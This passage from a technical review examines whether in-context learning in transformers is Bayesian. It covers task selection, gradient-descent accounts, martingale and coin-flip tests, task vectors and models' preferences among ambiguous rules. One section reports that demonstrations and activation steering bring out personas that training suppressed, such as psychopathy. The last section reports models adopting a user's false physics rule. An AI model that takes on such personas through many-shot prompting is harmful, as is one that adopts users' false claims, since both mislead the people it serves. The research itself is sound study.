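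They compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The first is optimal when the training tasks are the only possible tasks. It averages the training tasks' coefficients, weighting each task in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the task's total squared error on the demonstrations and σ² is the noise variance. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal when the coefficients can be any draw from the normal distribution.

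For example, suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and the prompt has ten noiseless demonstrations of slope 2.2, all at the input 1. With σ² at 0.25, as in the experiments, the first predictor favours slope 3 over slope 1 by 16 nats. It therefore predicts almost exactly 3, the nearer of the two training slopes, while ridge regression predicts 2.15.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor. They did well on training tasks and poorly on new ones, much as the GINC model trained on five concepts failed on unseen concepts. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the first predictor on new tasks.

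Extra training had opposite effects on either side of a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Just below it, training a transformer on more data from the same tasks made it less like ridge regression. Above it, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have achieved a lower training loss. Increasing the number of coefficients from 8 to 32 raised the threshold only to about 2¹⁶, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

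Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, but its broader prior gives some weight to new tasks, whereas the first predictor gives them none. The transformers that learned new tasks therefore acted as if their prior extended beyond the tasks they were trained on.

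Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They call the predictor restricted to the training tasks "memorizing" and the broader one "generalizing". A memorizing predictor has to store the whole list, so it is more complex, but it usually fits the training data better. If a network leans towards simple solutions and evidence builds up during training, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

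η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the data on average, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence accumulates. The model's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. With few tasks, the fit term soon overtakes the penalty and the network switches to memorizing. With more tasks, the list is longer and the memorizing predictor's advantage in fit shrinks, so the switch comes later. The log odds reach zero when

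N = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would delay the switch by a factor of four, and halving the advantage in fit as well would delay it by a factor of 16.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and fitted three constants to the trained transformers' outputs. The formula then predicted those outputs closely in three kinds of task, accounting for 97% of the variance on average in linear regression. The tests covered sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors were enough to describe the transformers' behaviour. Ordinary text may need many more predictors, and Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to count the tasks in such text.

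The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the threshold is fixed. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, transformers kept moving towards ridge regression even with four times the usual training. But when Wurgaft and colleagues trained models to estimate the mix of balls in an urn, they saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. On their account, a threshold appears when the switch to memorizing would come only after the experiment ends, and the switch may never come if the two predictors become nearly identical. They also found that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more, which fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging their smaller transformer raised its threshold.

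The mix of training tasks matters as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* finds that distributions with more extreme tasks help a model select the right task when prompts differ from the training data, but make it generalize worse, especially when data are scarce.

### Running a learning algorithm

Another family of accounts holds that a transformer carries out a learning algorithm while it reads the prompt. The best-known candidate is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. For a single slope w, each step is

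w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

where η is now the step size. Take demonstrations that pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, start at w = 0 and set η to 0.1. The slope becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, because the slope exists only in the numbers it computes for that prompt.

After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, the prediction for a query x is η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x), a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. A simplified form of attention can compute this kind of sum, so a transformer could carry out successive steps in successive layers.

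*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys the evidence. Garg and others trained transformers on linear functions and found that the models could fit new linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Akyürek and others proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, and found that trained transformers closely matched these methods. Selecting from a list of training tasks can't explain these results, because the new functions weren't on the list. A learning algorithm also explains why the example pairs matter and how the computation might take place.

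The view that models learn new tasks from demonstrations explains less well why random labels barely reduce performance in short prompts, or why the label "positive" is harder to reassign than "foo". Much of the evidence for this view comes from small transformers trained specifically to predict outputs from input-output pairs. Mao and colleagues point out that most had fewer than six layers, so the results may not carry over to large language models. Training on a broad range of functions also doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn an efficient algorithm. On one set of prompts with 20 demonstrations, Shi and colleagues' transformer trained on all quadratic functions had a mean squared error of 0.267, compared with 0.038 for ridge regression.

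The specific claim about gradient descent faces further objections. Zhou and colleagues report that Deutch and others found only a weak correlation between gradient descent and in-context learning and criticised the measures and baselines used in earlier studies. Shen and others found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of demonstrations. Fu and others argued that transformers trained on regression behave more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and converges exponentially faster.

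A learning algorithm still has to choose when several tasks fit. Suppose the inputs have two features and the only demonstration maps (1, 1) to 2. The rule could be to add the features or to double the first one. Gradient descent from zero changes both coefficients equally, so it learns to add them and gives 1 for the query (1, 0), where doubling would give 2. Ridge regression also treats the two features alike, because of its normal prior. A user who wanted doubling would need a demonstration in which the features differ, as they would with a model that chose between the two rules by recognising the task.

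## Whether trained models infer tasks as a Bayesian would

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can mean three things. As a claim about the ideal, it means that the best possible predictor for a mixture of tasks averages the predictions for each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability. As a claim about behaviour, it means that a trained model's outputs match those of this predictor. As a claim about mechanism, it means that the model internally represents something like a posterior over tasks and uses it to answer.

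The mathematical claim about the ideal predictor doesn't show that training reaches it. Even if a trained model's predictions match a Bayesian's, the model may not compute a posterior. Suppose that every bias of a coin is equally likely at first. After n flips with h heads, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A program that applies this formula matches the Bayesian's predictions exactly, but it stores only two counts and never computes a posterior, although one could be computed from those counts.

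### Predictions that drift

Comparing a language model with a Bayesian is difficult because nobody knows the model's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. The test applies to exchangeable data, in which every order of the same observations is equally probable, as with repeated flips of one coin.

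Take the coin formula after a single flip that landed heads. The probability of heads next is 2/3. Now draw a made-up flip from that prediction and treat it as real. Two times in three it is heads, and the probability rises to 3/4. Otherwise it is tails, and the probability falls to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, exactly where it started, because a made-up flip contains no information about the coin. This is the martingale property:

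p(next observation | data) = p(observation k steps ahead | data), for every k

Falck and colleagues use the example of a drug trial to show why it matters. A company with results for 50 of 100 patients could use a model to simulate the other 50, then decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's average prediction drifts as it reads its own simulated patients, the decision depends on how many patients the model simulated.

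Researchers gave models synthetic data, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages and correlations fell within the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, GPT-4 often outside it |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations for every model except GPT-3.5 |
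| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses | 80 | 40 | Deviations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence for this, because small errors compound. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers therefore focused on shorter continuations and removed outliers, which makes the failures on normally distributed numbers harder to dismiss.

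They also measured how quickly uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the models saw more flips. It shrank too slowly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tests, possibly because they had received instruction training.

### How models update on coin flips

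Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion by tracking models' predictions as coin flips arrived. Before any flips, every model they tested favoured heads. Telling the models how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on those without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing them three flips improved their predictions substantially, but even 100 flips did not make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

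Gupta and colleagues described the updates with a version of Bayes' rule that gradually discounts older flips. It keeps one running score for heads and another for tails. At each flip, it multiplies both scores by a factor γ, then adds one to the score of the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is the heads score divided by the sum of the two scores. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a smaller γ gives old flips less weight.

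The table shows some of their fitted values. The last two columns, which follow from the rule, give the weight of the newest flip in a long sequence and the predicted probability of heads after five heads followed by five tails, with both scores starting at one.

| Model | Fitted γ | Weight of newest flip | Heads after HHHHHTTTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 9% | 40% |
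| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 53% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 69% | 0.3% |

Ordinary updating would give 50% in every row. Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors rather than faulty updates. These values make that hard to accept for several of the models, because a prior loses influence as flips accumulate, while forgetting affects every prediction.

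Forgetting is not always an error, however. The researchers fitted γ to sequences in which the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. A Bayesian who expected coins to change would also favour recent flips and would not treat the flips as exchangeable.

A forgetful predictor can pass the martingale test. Suppose it gives heads a probability p and will give the next flip a weight w. If it samples heads, its new probability is (1 − w)p + w, and if it samples tails, (1 − w)p. Weighted by p and 1 − p, these average to p, so there is no drift on average, even though the predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for exchangeable Bayesian inference, although failing it is evidence against. The check on uncertainty would be more likely to expose this predictor, because the predictor never learns from more than the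 last few flips.

Larger models can miss the Bayesian answer in the opposite direction from smaller ones. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 coin flips, shown one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' estimates of the coin's bias often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often overshot towards 0% or 100%. The way the researchers measured these estimates may explain part of the overshoot. They asked each model to predict the next flip and treated the probability it gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the bias. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model could have estimated the bias correctly and still put nearly all its probability on heads.

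In another test, Samanta and colleagues showed models up to 50 film ratings from one of four types of user. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the user's rating of another film. The Bayesian reference had fuller information about each type than the models did, so they were bound to fall somewhat short of it. Still, a model can apparently infer a hidden variable without making full use of it in its predictions.

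### Whether order sensitivity refutes the Bayesian account

An exact Bayesian who takes the data to be exchangeable gives the same prediction for every order of the demonstrations. Language models often don't, so this version of the Bayesian account is false. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue for measuring the size of the deviation rather than treating it as a yes-or-no refutation. They measure it as the extra log loss relative to a Bayesian reference, which equals the sum of the KL divergences between the two sets of predictions.

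In the example of five heads and five tails, the Bayesian prediction is 50%. A forgetful predictor that gives 36% has a KL divergence of 0.04 nats on the next flip, while one that gives 2% has a divergence of about 1.2 nats. Both predictions depend on the order of the flips, but only the first would be a useful approximation to the Bayesian one.

Chlon and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the models just repeat the observed frequencies. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there was little data. After a single head, for example, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, while the coin formula gives 67%. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position.

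If we allow any prior, including priors under which the order of examples matters, almost any consistent set of predictions can be called Bayesian, so the account rules out very little. It is testable only when someone specifies the candidate tasks and the prior in advance, or fits them on some prompts and predicts the model's behaviour on others.

### Sudden changes of behaviour

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models sequences of heads and tails that followed a simple repeating pattern. With little context, the models continued with flips that looked random. As the pattern went on, they switched abruptly to repeating it. When asked whether a sequence came from a random process, the models also changed their answer sharply, from confidently random to confidently non-random.

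The researchers took this as a sign of model selection, in which a predictor uses only its most probable hypothesis rather than averaging over all of them. But averaging can also produce a fairly sudden change. Suppose a predictor starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of "random" over "repeats heads, tails, tails". Each flip that fits has probability 1 under the pattern and 1/2 under "random", so it doubles the odds of the pattern. The pattern's posterior weight rises from 11% after seven such flips to 50% after ten and 89% after thirteen. The change would show selection only if it were more abrupt than averaging could produce from the same evidence.

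In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) wrote this kind of calculation as an equation and fitted it to a language model. They combined demonstrations with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states. The vector was the average internal state for prompts that express a concept, minus the average for contrasting prompts.

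Their main tests used five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each demonstration asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and gave the persona's answer. If o is the odds that the model favours the persona over its usual behaviour, the equation is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, m is the strength of the steering, b is the prior log odds, and a is the effect of steering. In this equation γ is the strength of the evidence, not a forgetting factor. Under Bayes' rule with independent demonstrations, evidence would grow in proportion to N, which corresponds to α = 0. A positive α means each new demonstration counts for less than the one before.

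The equation makes three predictions:

- The probability of the persona's answer should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) increases.
- It should also follow an S-shaped curve as the steering becomes stronger.
- The two effects should add in log odds, so that steering changes how many demonstrations it takes to reach even odds.

The number of demonstrations needed for even odds is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

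With b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model reaches even odds at 36 demonstrations without steering. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers this to 16, and steering away from it with m = −1 raises it to 64.

The researchers fitted the four constants to Llama 3.1 8B's average behaviour with up to 128 demonstrations, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. Predicted and observed behaviour had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas, and predicted and observed values of N* had a correlation of 0.97. Similar curves appeared when demonstrations swapped the sentiment labels on financial sentences. Such predictions could help developers estimate how many examples in a long prompt would bring out a behaviour that training had suppressed.

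The fit is good evidence about average behaviour when there are two alternatives, but it doesn't show that individual answers follow the equation. Steering worked only in certain layers and stopped working when the vector was too large. Interpreting steering as a change in the prior goes beyond the data, because a clear instruction that appears once would also add a constant to the log odds and would look the same in the equation as a different prior.

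### Moving a task from one prompt to another

None of these results requires a posterior inside the model. To look for one, researchers study the model's internal states. In 2023, Hendel and others introduced the "task vector", which is the internal state at a single position near the end of a prompt with demonstrations. Using this state while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations can make it do the same task. The "function vector" of Todd and others is instead the sum of the average outputs of a small number of attention heads.

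Researchers test such vectors by activation patching. For example, they might run a model on demonstrations of antonyms and save some of its internal state, then run it on the word "fast" alone and replace the corresponding state with the saved one. If the model now answers "slow", the saved state carried enough information to make it give antonyms. Researchers also patch random heads for comparison.

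Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, a small classifier that tries to read information from internal states. A probe can find information the model never uses, whereas patching shows that changing the state changes the answer. But a successful patch doesn't show whether the vector holds a single task or weights for several.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, small enough to trace in detail, on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are like hidden Markov models but with visible states. The network used one of four circuits, depending on the number of chains and the length of training.

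| Circuit | What it extracts from the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | How often each state occurs | Repeats those frequencies |
| Recognition by frequency | How often each state occurs | Retrieves a training chain's stored probabilities for the current state |
| Transition counting | What followed earlier occurrences of the current state | Repeats those frequencies |
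| Recognition by transition | An average over encodings of all neighbouring pairs | Retrieves a training chain's stored probabilities for the current state |

In the circuit that recognises chains by their transitions, the average over pairs works as a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network made predictions using chain B's probabilities. During training, the vector's information about the chain rose towards the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains. A linear decoder indicated that the vector represented the posterior over chains rather than the transition counts themselves, which is direct evidence of an internal posterior in this small network.

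The transition-counting circuit has no such vector. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them, a mechanism called an induction head. Its predictions closely match those of the best predictor for chains the network has never seen. That predictor is also Bayesian, with a prior over all possible chains. Gibson and colleagues show that a simplified form of the recognition circuit can also generalize in this way under some designs. Two networks could therefore make the same near-Bayesian predictions even if only one represented a posterior over tasks.

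A transformer may also only approximate a posterior. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences in which each token depends on one of several earlier positions. The network has to infer how often each position is the one that matters, and the exact Bayesian answer has no simple formula. They constructed a three-layer transformer that computes how likely each position was to have produced each token. If one position gives the token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the transformer assigns them 75% and 25% of the credit. It then adds up the credit over the sequence and converts the totals into weights.

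D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that this procedure is a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Transformers they trained from scratch had closely matching predictions and attention patterns. It is still unclear how far this or Gibson and colleagues' posterior applies to large language models, whose possible tasks nobody has listed.

### When the prompt supports more than one task

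*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that several pretrained models could do distinct tasks simultaneously when the prompt contained examples of each, a behaviour it calls task superposition. Larger models predicted the distribution of tasks better. The paper also presents evidence that the models mix the tasks' vectors internally.

A model that gives mixed answers may still be certain about the task. Suppose three demonstrations translate a word into French and one translates it into German. A Bayesian who assumed that one task produced all four, with the 5% label noise of the duck and bear example, would favour French by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. A Bayesian who thought each line might use a different language would divide the next answer between French and German, roughly in proportion to the examples, and could be sure that the source mixes two tasks. Output probabilities of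 75% and 25% could come from such a mixture or from an ambiguous prompt, where the same demonstration fits two tasks but only one is intended.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which one demonstration contradicted the rest. The model had to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for in one task and learn invented words in the other. A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The drop persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. In 81% of the cases where the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3 4B followed the corrupted operation.

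With 5% label noise, seven demonstrations of one rule and one of another would favour the majority rule by 19⁶, or about 47 million to 1. A Bayesian would ignore the conflicting demonstration unless it expected very noisy labels. Even a predictor that expected the source to mix two rules would follow the minority rule in only about one answer in eight. The position of the corrupted demonstration also affected how much damage it did, although all the demonstrations were equally informative.

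Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers. To see when a rule began to influence the answer, Jiao and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at each layer into a prediction. Confidence in either rule appeared only in late layers. In one late layer, corruption lowered the probability of the correct rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the corrupted rule from 0 to 0.22.

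The model had evidence for the right rule but still gave the wrong one too much weight. Jiao and colleagues therefore propose that the error arises in two phases. First, certain attention heads attend too heavily to particular positions and pass on the conflicting rule. Later heads then fail to resolve the conflict in favour of the majority. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, which supports the idea that they contribute to the errors.

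### Reading out the inferred task

Liu and colleagues asked models directly which rule they had inferred, and the models often misstated rules that they could partly apply. Following the stated rules was only 50% to 63% accurate on new cases, where guessing would be 50% accurate, and would have overturned 32% to 39% of the models' correct direct answers. No model ever identified exactly the attributes that mattered. On average, models named about seven of the seven or eight attributes in each example.

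Training could separate the ability to state a rule from the ability to use it. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to do both, and it recovered 97% of new rules. A version trained only to state rules recovered 96%, but its direct answers fell to chance. A model's description of its task can therefore be right when its answers are wrong, or the reverse.

Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tried to read the task from internal states instead. They found 122 attention heads in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that carry information about the next step in a program. They added up the heads' outputs, inserted the resulting vector into a separate run of the same model, and asked the model what operation was under way. Its descriptions matched the step more than 90% of the time when the outputs came from just before the code for that step began. Inserting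 the same vector while the model worked on a program in another language usually made it write that step in that language.

The method was less successful with demonstrations. Across 39 tasks, it named the rule 36% of the time on average. It did so more than 80% of the time for antonyms, countries' capitals and people's occupations, but less than 20% of the time for translation into Spanish or German. For prompts that combined or mixed tasks, where a list of candidate tasks would be most useful, it named at least one of the rules in only 21% of cases.

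The coding experiments also suggest that the model keeps using the task description as it writes, rather than fixing the goal at the start. When Sharma and colleagues changed what 250 heads read from the description partway through a program, the model switched to the other description's next step about 94% of the time. A readout at one position may therefore not reveal which task the model will follow later.

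Even a perfect readout wouldn't show whether the prompt was ambiguous. In the coffee example, a readout of "write the three-letter words" would show which rule the model was about to use, but not whether the demonstration had eliminated the rule "write the words containing the letter t", because a strong prior could produce the same readout. If the readout included both rules, the model might be uncertain between them, or it might have inferred that the examples came from a mixture, and a readout that included only one rule could have missed the other.

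Patching could narrow these possibilities. A researcher could save the task vector from the ambiguous coffee prompt and insert it into a run on "The train was late", where the two rules require different answers. If the model split its probability between "The, train, late" and "The, was", the vector would have preserved both rules. If nearly all the probability went to one answer, the model would have favoured that rule before it received an input that distinguished them. The researcher would still have to change the demonstrations to find out whether they or the prior produced the result.

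## Which task a model picks when several fit

A query like "The train was late" can also reveal which rule a model prefers without any access to its internal states. Researchers write demonstrations on which two rules agree, then test the model on separating inputs. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, set this out formally. Let h₁ and h₂ be rules that give each text the label 0 or 1, and let f(x) be the model's answer for text x after it has read the demonstrations. The preference for h₁ is

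(number of test inputs where f(x) = h₁(x)) / (number of test inputs)

The rules disagree on every test input, so each answer follows exactly one of them, and the two preferences add up to 100%. A result near 0% or 100% shows a clear preference. A result near 50% could mean that the model has no preference, that it cannot apply either rule, or that it gives the same label every time, since each rule assigns that label to half of the test inputs.

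### People and models on AmbiBench

AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs. One pair is "animal" and "outdoors", from the duck and bear example. Another is religious leaders and pronoun gender, and the third is proper nouns and negation. Tamkin and colleagues tested each model on 720 prompts per condition and hired people online to do the same tasks.

In the first experiment, both rules in a pair fitted the two demonstrations. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" had the label X and "The director is in the museum" had the label Y. The two rules gave different labels for the query, such as "The hiker is in the meadow". An instruction either named the relevant feature or stated that the category was withheld.

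When the category was withheld, the prompt didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, and people and many models scored about 50%. However, people scored 100% on negation. This suggests that they preferred negation to proper nouns when both fit, since someone who always chose negation would get every such prompt right but every matching prompt for proper nouns wrong. On average, though, fewer than ten people did each task.

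When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. Both were trained further on human feedback, including answers that people wrote or rated highly. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did much worse, as did smaller models trained on feedback.

The second experiment always withheld the category. Models and people labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the correct label after each. The first label shows only which letter goes with which feature under each rule. Each later sentence has a 1/2 chance of separating the rules, because the two features vary independently. The chance that both rules still fit after n labelled sentences is therefore (1/2)^(n−1), which is 1/16 after five sentences and 1/512 after ten. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal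 learner that guesses until only one rule fits the examples and then makes no mistakes.

The feedback-trained text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, though the participants may have been tired or distracted by the end. They did about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which beat the 175-billion-parameter version. Feedback training made the smaller model less accurate but the larger one much more accurate, so the best results required both size and feedback training. However, OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the feedback-trained models, so the comparison may include other differences. All the models did much worse than the oracle, so they were not making full use of the evidence in the prompt.

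Feedback training might help because some of its prompts contain ambiguous examples. To test this, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter model on 272 AmbiBench prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 on all three splits of the tasks and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied produced no improvement, so practice with the format was not enough, and the model seems to have learned from the ambiguity.

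In the cloud-storage case, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose a region to match the person's name. A single separating demonstration largely prevented this. When the researchers added one that placed storage for someone with a Greek name, for example, in the Japanese region, the model chose that region almost every time for other Greek names.

### Sentiment over punctuation

Si and colleagues used real text instead of templates. In one of their prompts, every positive review was about a film and every negative review was about a restaurant, so the labels could mean either sentiment or source. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight for each of the uninformative labels "1" and "0". The researchers ran three sets of prompts for each pair of rules and tested each on 1,200 separating inputs.

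The study compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002. It paired each dataset's usual task with several alternatives, such as judging the length of the text or checking for a particular word. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the usual task.

| Usual task | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 45.8% | 45.9% |
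| Does one sentence follow from another? | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Is the answer to the question yes? | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models' answers strongly favored sentiment. On the two tasks that involve a pair of texts, the original GPT-3's answers tended to follow the alternative to the usual task. For example, when the demonstrations didn't show whether the labels depended on logical entailment or on the text's genre, 88.5% of its answers followed genre. The feedback-trained model's answers favored the usual task in both cases.

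Si and colleagues then tried four ways to move the models towards the alternative rule. They replaced half of the demonstrations with separating ones, used label words that hinted at the rule, added an instruction that stated it, or followed each demonstrated input with a sentence explaining the label. These are the shares of answers that followed the alternative rule, averaged across all four datasets.

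| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Eight separating demonstrations | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| Label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |

On average, stating the rule did not help the original GPT-3, but it helped text-davinci-002 slightly more than eight separating demonstrations did. Results varied widely between rules. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed four alternatives to sentiment.

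| Change to the prompt | Film or restaurant | Length | Words in capitals | Final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Eight separating demonstrations | 99.3% | 23.9% | 43.8% | 2.0% |
| Label words | 99.5% | 72.3% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Instruction | 98.9% | 18.9% | 38.3% | 14.6% |
| Explanations | 73.6% | 57.4% | 44.0% | 49.5% |

Every change to the prompt overcame the preference for sentiment when the alternative was the source of the review. When the alternative was whether the review ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop, eight demonstrations that separated the two tasks made almost no difference. Explanations brought the punctuation result to 49.5%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

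### Why separating examples sometimes failed

As with the small models that ignored flipped labels, the model may have had an extremely strong prior or treated labels as weak evidence. If it assumed that 5% of labels were wrong, its prior odds for sentiment would have had to exceed about 17 billion to 1 (19⁸). But treating labels as weak evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of examples was enough to establish the film-or-restaurant rule.

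The model may also have had trouble detecting the feature, which would explain why even a direct instruction to use punctuation had little effect, since the instruction made the task clear. Si and colleagues suggest the same difficulty in a similar case, where the alternative rule was whether all the words of one sentence appeared in another. However, the original GPT-3 followed the punctuation rule 26.9% of the time after the same kind of separating demonstrations, compared with 2.0% for text-davinci-002. The original model also responded more to separating demonstrations about length and capitals. If it could detect these features, its successor probably could too, so feedback training may have made the preference for sentiment harder to overcome.

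Measuring how much the separating examples affected the answer would help distinguish these explanations. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi et al., 2024) tested ways to do this. In one of its tasks, most demonstrations turned two letters into four, which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single demonstration that turned three letters into five ruled out doubling. The method that usually identified this demonstration best was hiding each demonstration in turn and measuring how the probabilities of the answers changed. Ye and colleagues had first fine-tuned their models to use the separating example, so their results don't show how often a model without this fine-tuning would use it.

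If hiding the punctuation examples had changed nothing, that would have meant text-davinci-002 was not using them. If it had lowered the probability of the punctuation answer, that would have meant the model was using them but giving sentiment more weight.

### When the demonstrated rule is false

OpenAI has long since replaced the models in these experiments. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests newer models on a related choice, whether to apply a demonstrated rule to the query at all. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 prompts, made from five versions each of 700 false theories in subjects such as physics, statistics and history.

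In one prompt, the user presents their own theory of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time. They give three worked examples that use this formula, then ask for the actual average net force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. In real physics, the force depends on the change in velocity, so the answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

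The benchmark counts only the real answer as correct. These are the results for six models from 2026.

| Model | Real answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% |

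All but one of the models followed the false rule more often than they gave the real answer. Text-davinci-002 had the opposite problem with punctuation, keeping to its usual reading despite eight examples against it. The two tests differ, though, because real physics does not fit the demonstrations in the mechanics prompt. It gives 2 newtons for the first example, where the user's answer is 6. The model therefore has to infer whether the query follows the same rule as the demonstrations, while most of the theory in earlier sections assumes that it does.

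It is also debatable whether 24 is a mistake. The user asks for the "actual average net force" but has already used those words to define the quantity in the new theory. A user who wanted a fourth worked example could have written the same prompt. The benchmark measures how often models favor established facts over the user's rule, so a model can score badly by adopting the user's definitions.

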